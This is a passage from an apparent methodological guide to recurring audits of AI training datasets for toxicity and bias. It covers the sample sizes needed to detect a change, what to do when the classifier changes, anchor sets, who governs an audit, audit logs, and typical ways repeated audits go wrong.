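| Elapsed time | Rescore the anchor set and compare images with updated lists of illegal ones |

Many datasets already have a release process that an audit could be tied to. *The German Commons* (2025) describes plans to update its corpus of openly licensed German text when significant new collections appear, and to publish a list of changes with each version. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), which presents a set of mathematical problems for testing models, includes a commitment to check at every major version whether the problems have leaked into public training data. The same commitment would work for audits of toxicity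 or bias.

Complaints are useful only if somebody has to act on them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed. One of the dataset's authors replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, although LAION could have deleted the link.

Searching each new crawl for known problems is practical. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed a 363-gigabyte FineWeb snapshot in under nine hours. An auditor could then run a saved list of searches on the index.

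### How many documents it takes to detect a change

An auditor who wants to detect a change needs a larger sample than one who wants a rough estimate, because both rounds have sampling error. If *p₁* is the old share and *p₂* the new one, each round needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). Take a corpus that starts at 2.0% toxic, close to the figure *Towards Safer Pretraining* gives for C4. To detect a rise to 2.5%, the auditor needs

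n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0244) / 0.005² ≈ 13,800 documents per round

One person reading a document a minute would need nearly six working weeks for each round. Detecting a rise to 3.0% would take only about 3,800 documents per round, and detecting a rise to 2.2% about 81,000. With 1,000 documents per round, the auditor would have only a 12% chance of detecting the rise to 2.5%, so a report of "no significant change" from such a sample is very weak evidence that the rate has stayed the same.

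The formula assumes that every label is correct. A classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 3.56% of documents before the rise and 3.95% after it. Because the gap is smaller and there are more false alarms, the auditor would need about 37,000 documents per round, which would be hard to label by hand but easy to label with a classifier.

### Sampling the additions or the whole corpus

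Suppose a developer has 90 million documents, of which 2% are toxic, and adds 10 million, of which 6% are toxic. The toxic share of the whole corpus rises to 2.4%. An auditor who resamples the whole corpus would need about 21,000 documents per round to detect that rise. If the auditor instead compared the added documents with the old ones, about 370 of each would be enough to detect the difference in their toxicity rates.

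Resampling the whole corpus can therefore hide a very bad addition. The spam network in the Slovak corpus makes up 5.3% of all documents, but 38.7% of those from one crawl in early 2023. Sampling that crawl before adding it would almost certainly have revealed the spam.

Sampling only the additions misses the effects of a new filter applied to the old documents, or of a decision to repeat some sources more often in training. It can also miss a slow decline, in which every addition is slightly worse than the corpus but stays within the limit. And an auditor can't tell from the additions alone whether they make the corpus more skewed. A batch in which 60% of the people are men would skew a balanced corpus, but would make one with 70% men more balanced.

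The best plan is to sample every addition, and to resample the whole dataset when the filters or the mix of sources change. If neither has changed and both results came from the same instrument, the auditor can combine the old result with the new one, weighted by each part's share of the dataset (0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 6.0% = 2.4%).

Single crawls also vary a lot, so limits based on the whole corpus can cause false alarms. Šuppa and colleagues set seven alarms, each at 1.2 times the share measured in the whole corpus, and found that ordinary variation in a single crawl can set off all of them. For a single crawl, it makes more sense to base the limit on the variation among earlier crawls. This variation is also a reason for caution about the Chinese series, which has only one crawl per year.

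### When the classifier changes

Suppose an old classifier flags 3.0% of the anchor set and its replacement flags 2.2%. If the flagged share of the corpus also falls from 3.0% to 2.2% between an audit that used the old classifier and one that used the new, the data may not have changed.

The most informative approach is to use last year's sample as the anchor set and run both classifiers on both years' samples. With 10,000 documents in each, the results might be:

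| | Last year's sample | This year's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| New classifier | 2.2% | 2.7% |

Each classifier, used on its own for both years, shows that toxicity rose by at least a fifth. An auditor who instead compared last year's published figure with this year's new one would report a fall from 3.0% to 2.7%. If one classifier had shown a rise and the other a fall, people would have had to read the documents that the two classified differently.

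Multiplying old figures by 2.2/3.0 would not reliably make them comparable with new ones, because the effect of a new classifier depends on the text. When Pozzobon and colleagues used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the output of several methods for making language models less toxic, some scores changed far more than others. UDDIA's average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of the method's publication.

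They recommend that public benchmarks rescore a control set whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores have changed, the organisers should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove any result they can't update. Auditors can also rescore their old samples if they have kept them, but they must run the old and new tools side by side while both still work. Perspective closes at the end of the month, so auditors who use it must do this before then.

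An anchor set also goes out of date. A new classifier may detect the insults of 2022 but miss those of 2026, so auditors should add some recent documents at each round and report results for the old and new parts separately. They should also keep the set away from anyone building filters, who might adjust a filter until the anchor set looked clean.

Annotators' standards can change too. In the Slovak audit, the researchers clarified what counted as junk after the annotator had labelled 117 of the 255 documents. The annotator reviewed those labels and kept them, but did not judge the documents again from scratch. Mixing some old documents into each new batch, without telling the annotators which ones are old, would reveal a change in their standards.

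### Who decides, and by what limits

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company can audit its own AI systems before release. The auditors first settle the purpose of the audit and the principles the system should meet. They then identify the people involved, collect the documentation, run tests, and work with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems they find. The results can lead a company to abandon a product. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a tool for predicting child abuse might be delayed or cancelled.

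The company should name in advance the person who can stop the release of a training dataset, and that person should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date. Otherwise, auditors who find a serious problem may have nobody to report it to except the team that wants to start training.

Internal auditors can see data that companies keep from outsiders, but they share their employer's interests. Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management, and treat them as only one part of a wider system of checks. Hartmann and colleagues want toxicity classifiers to be audited by people who don't maintain the classifiers and are independent of those who do. For datasets, a reasonable compromise is for staff to run the routine audits while an outsider relabels a random part of each sample and checks that nobody has changed the anchor set.

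Everyone should agree on the limits before seeing the results. Safety engineers usually set a level of risk below which they will tolerate a hazard, and Raji and colleagues suggest developing similar limits for ethical problems, though they admit this is hard. Everyone should also agree in advance on what to do if a result is unclear. Suppose the limit is 2.5% and a sample of 13,800 documents gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points. The true share could be on either side of the limit, so the agreed rule might require a larger sample before anyone uses the data.

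The people who read the samples need protection as well. Šuppa and colleagues warned their annotator to expect explicit material and let them skip any document or stop at any time. Efficient sampling can make the work more distressing because it can raise the share of toxic documents. In the earlier stratified sampling example, about one document in five was toxic, compared with one in twenty in a random sample.

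Annotators will probably skip the worst documents, so auditors should count skipped documents separately. If annotators find 345 toxic documents in a sample of 13,800 and skip 30 others, the toxic share is between 2.5% and 2.7%.

### Linking each finding to a change

The datasheets mentioned earlier also cover maintenance. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) ask a dataset's makers who maintains it, how often they will update it, where they list errors and what happens to old versions. The makers should revise the datasheet with each new version of the data. Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains, so a recurring audit needs its own log.

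Raji and colleagues borrow a suitable format from makers of medical devices, who must keep a file documenting every stage of a product's design. For a dataset, each entry could record the finding, the evidence, the decision, the person responsible, the version in which the data changed and the result of a later check.

To make their findings easy to act on, Šuppa and colleagues published software that lists every document their rules match. Deleting these would remove 6.1% of the corpus's documents and 16.3% of its words. When they reran the tests on the reduced corpus, the seven rules matched nothing, but the share of documents with an unrelated fault, an impossible confidence score for the language label, rose from 40.4% to 41.5%. The share rose because the corpus had shrunk, not because new faults had appeared. The log should therefore include counts as well as percentages.

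A clear record also helps people who have built on an older version of a dataset. When Aubin and colleagues assembled their image dataset, they checked its LAION images against the cleaned Re-LAION release and dropped 1.29 million that were missing from that release.

### How repeated audits go wrong

A changed threshold can look like a change in the data. The usual sign is a jump in the share of items flagged while the average score hardly moves. If the auditor has kept the raw scores, recounting them at the old threshold takes minutes.

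Dead links can make an image dataset look cleaner. Suppose an auditor finds 200 sexual images among 10,000 one year. By the next year only 8,000 still load, and 100 of those are sexual. The share has fallen from 2% to 1.25%, although nobody has removed anything from the dataset. A drop in successful downloads is the warning sign, and the auditor should compare only images that loaded in both years.

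Small groups can disappear from a report when they fall below a minimum sample size. Readers may then assume the problem has gone, so the auditor should keep the group in the table and mark it as not measured. The software for the Slovak tests works this way. When Šuppa and colleagues ran it on the original FineWeb2 release, which lacks some of the stored information, it marked five of the seven tests as unmeasurable instead of reporting that they found nothing.

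Auditors who make many comparisons will get some alarms by chance. With 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real changes, they should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87%. A single alarm among dozens of normal results is a typical sign of a false alarm. Using a stricter level for each comparison (0.05 / 40 = 0.00125) solves the problem but raises the sample needed in the earlier example from 13,800 to about 29,000. Drawing a fresh sample for only the group that set off the alarm usually takes less work, and a false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction.

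The most serious failure is a report that leads to no changes. The same finding appears in audit after audit, often in the same words, and the log lacks a decision or a person responsible. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing what was changed in response to each finding. Auditors can also begin each report with the unresolved findings from the last one, so that whoever approves the next release has to fix them or explain in writing why not.
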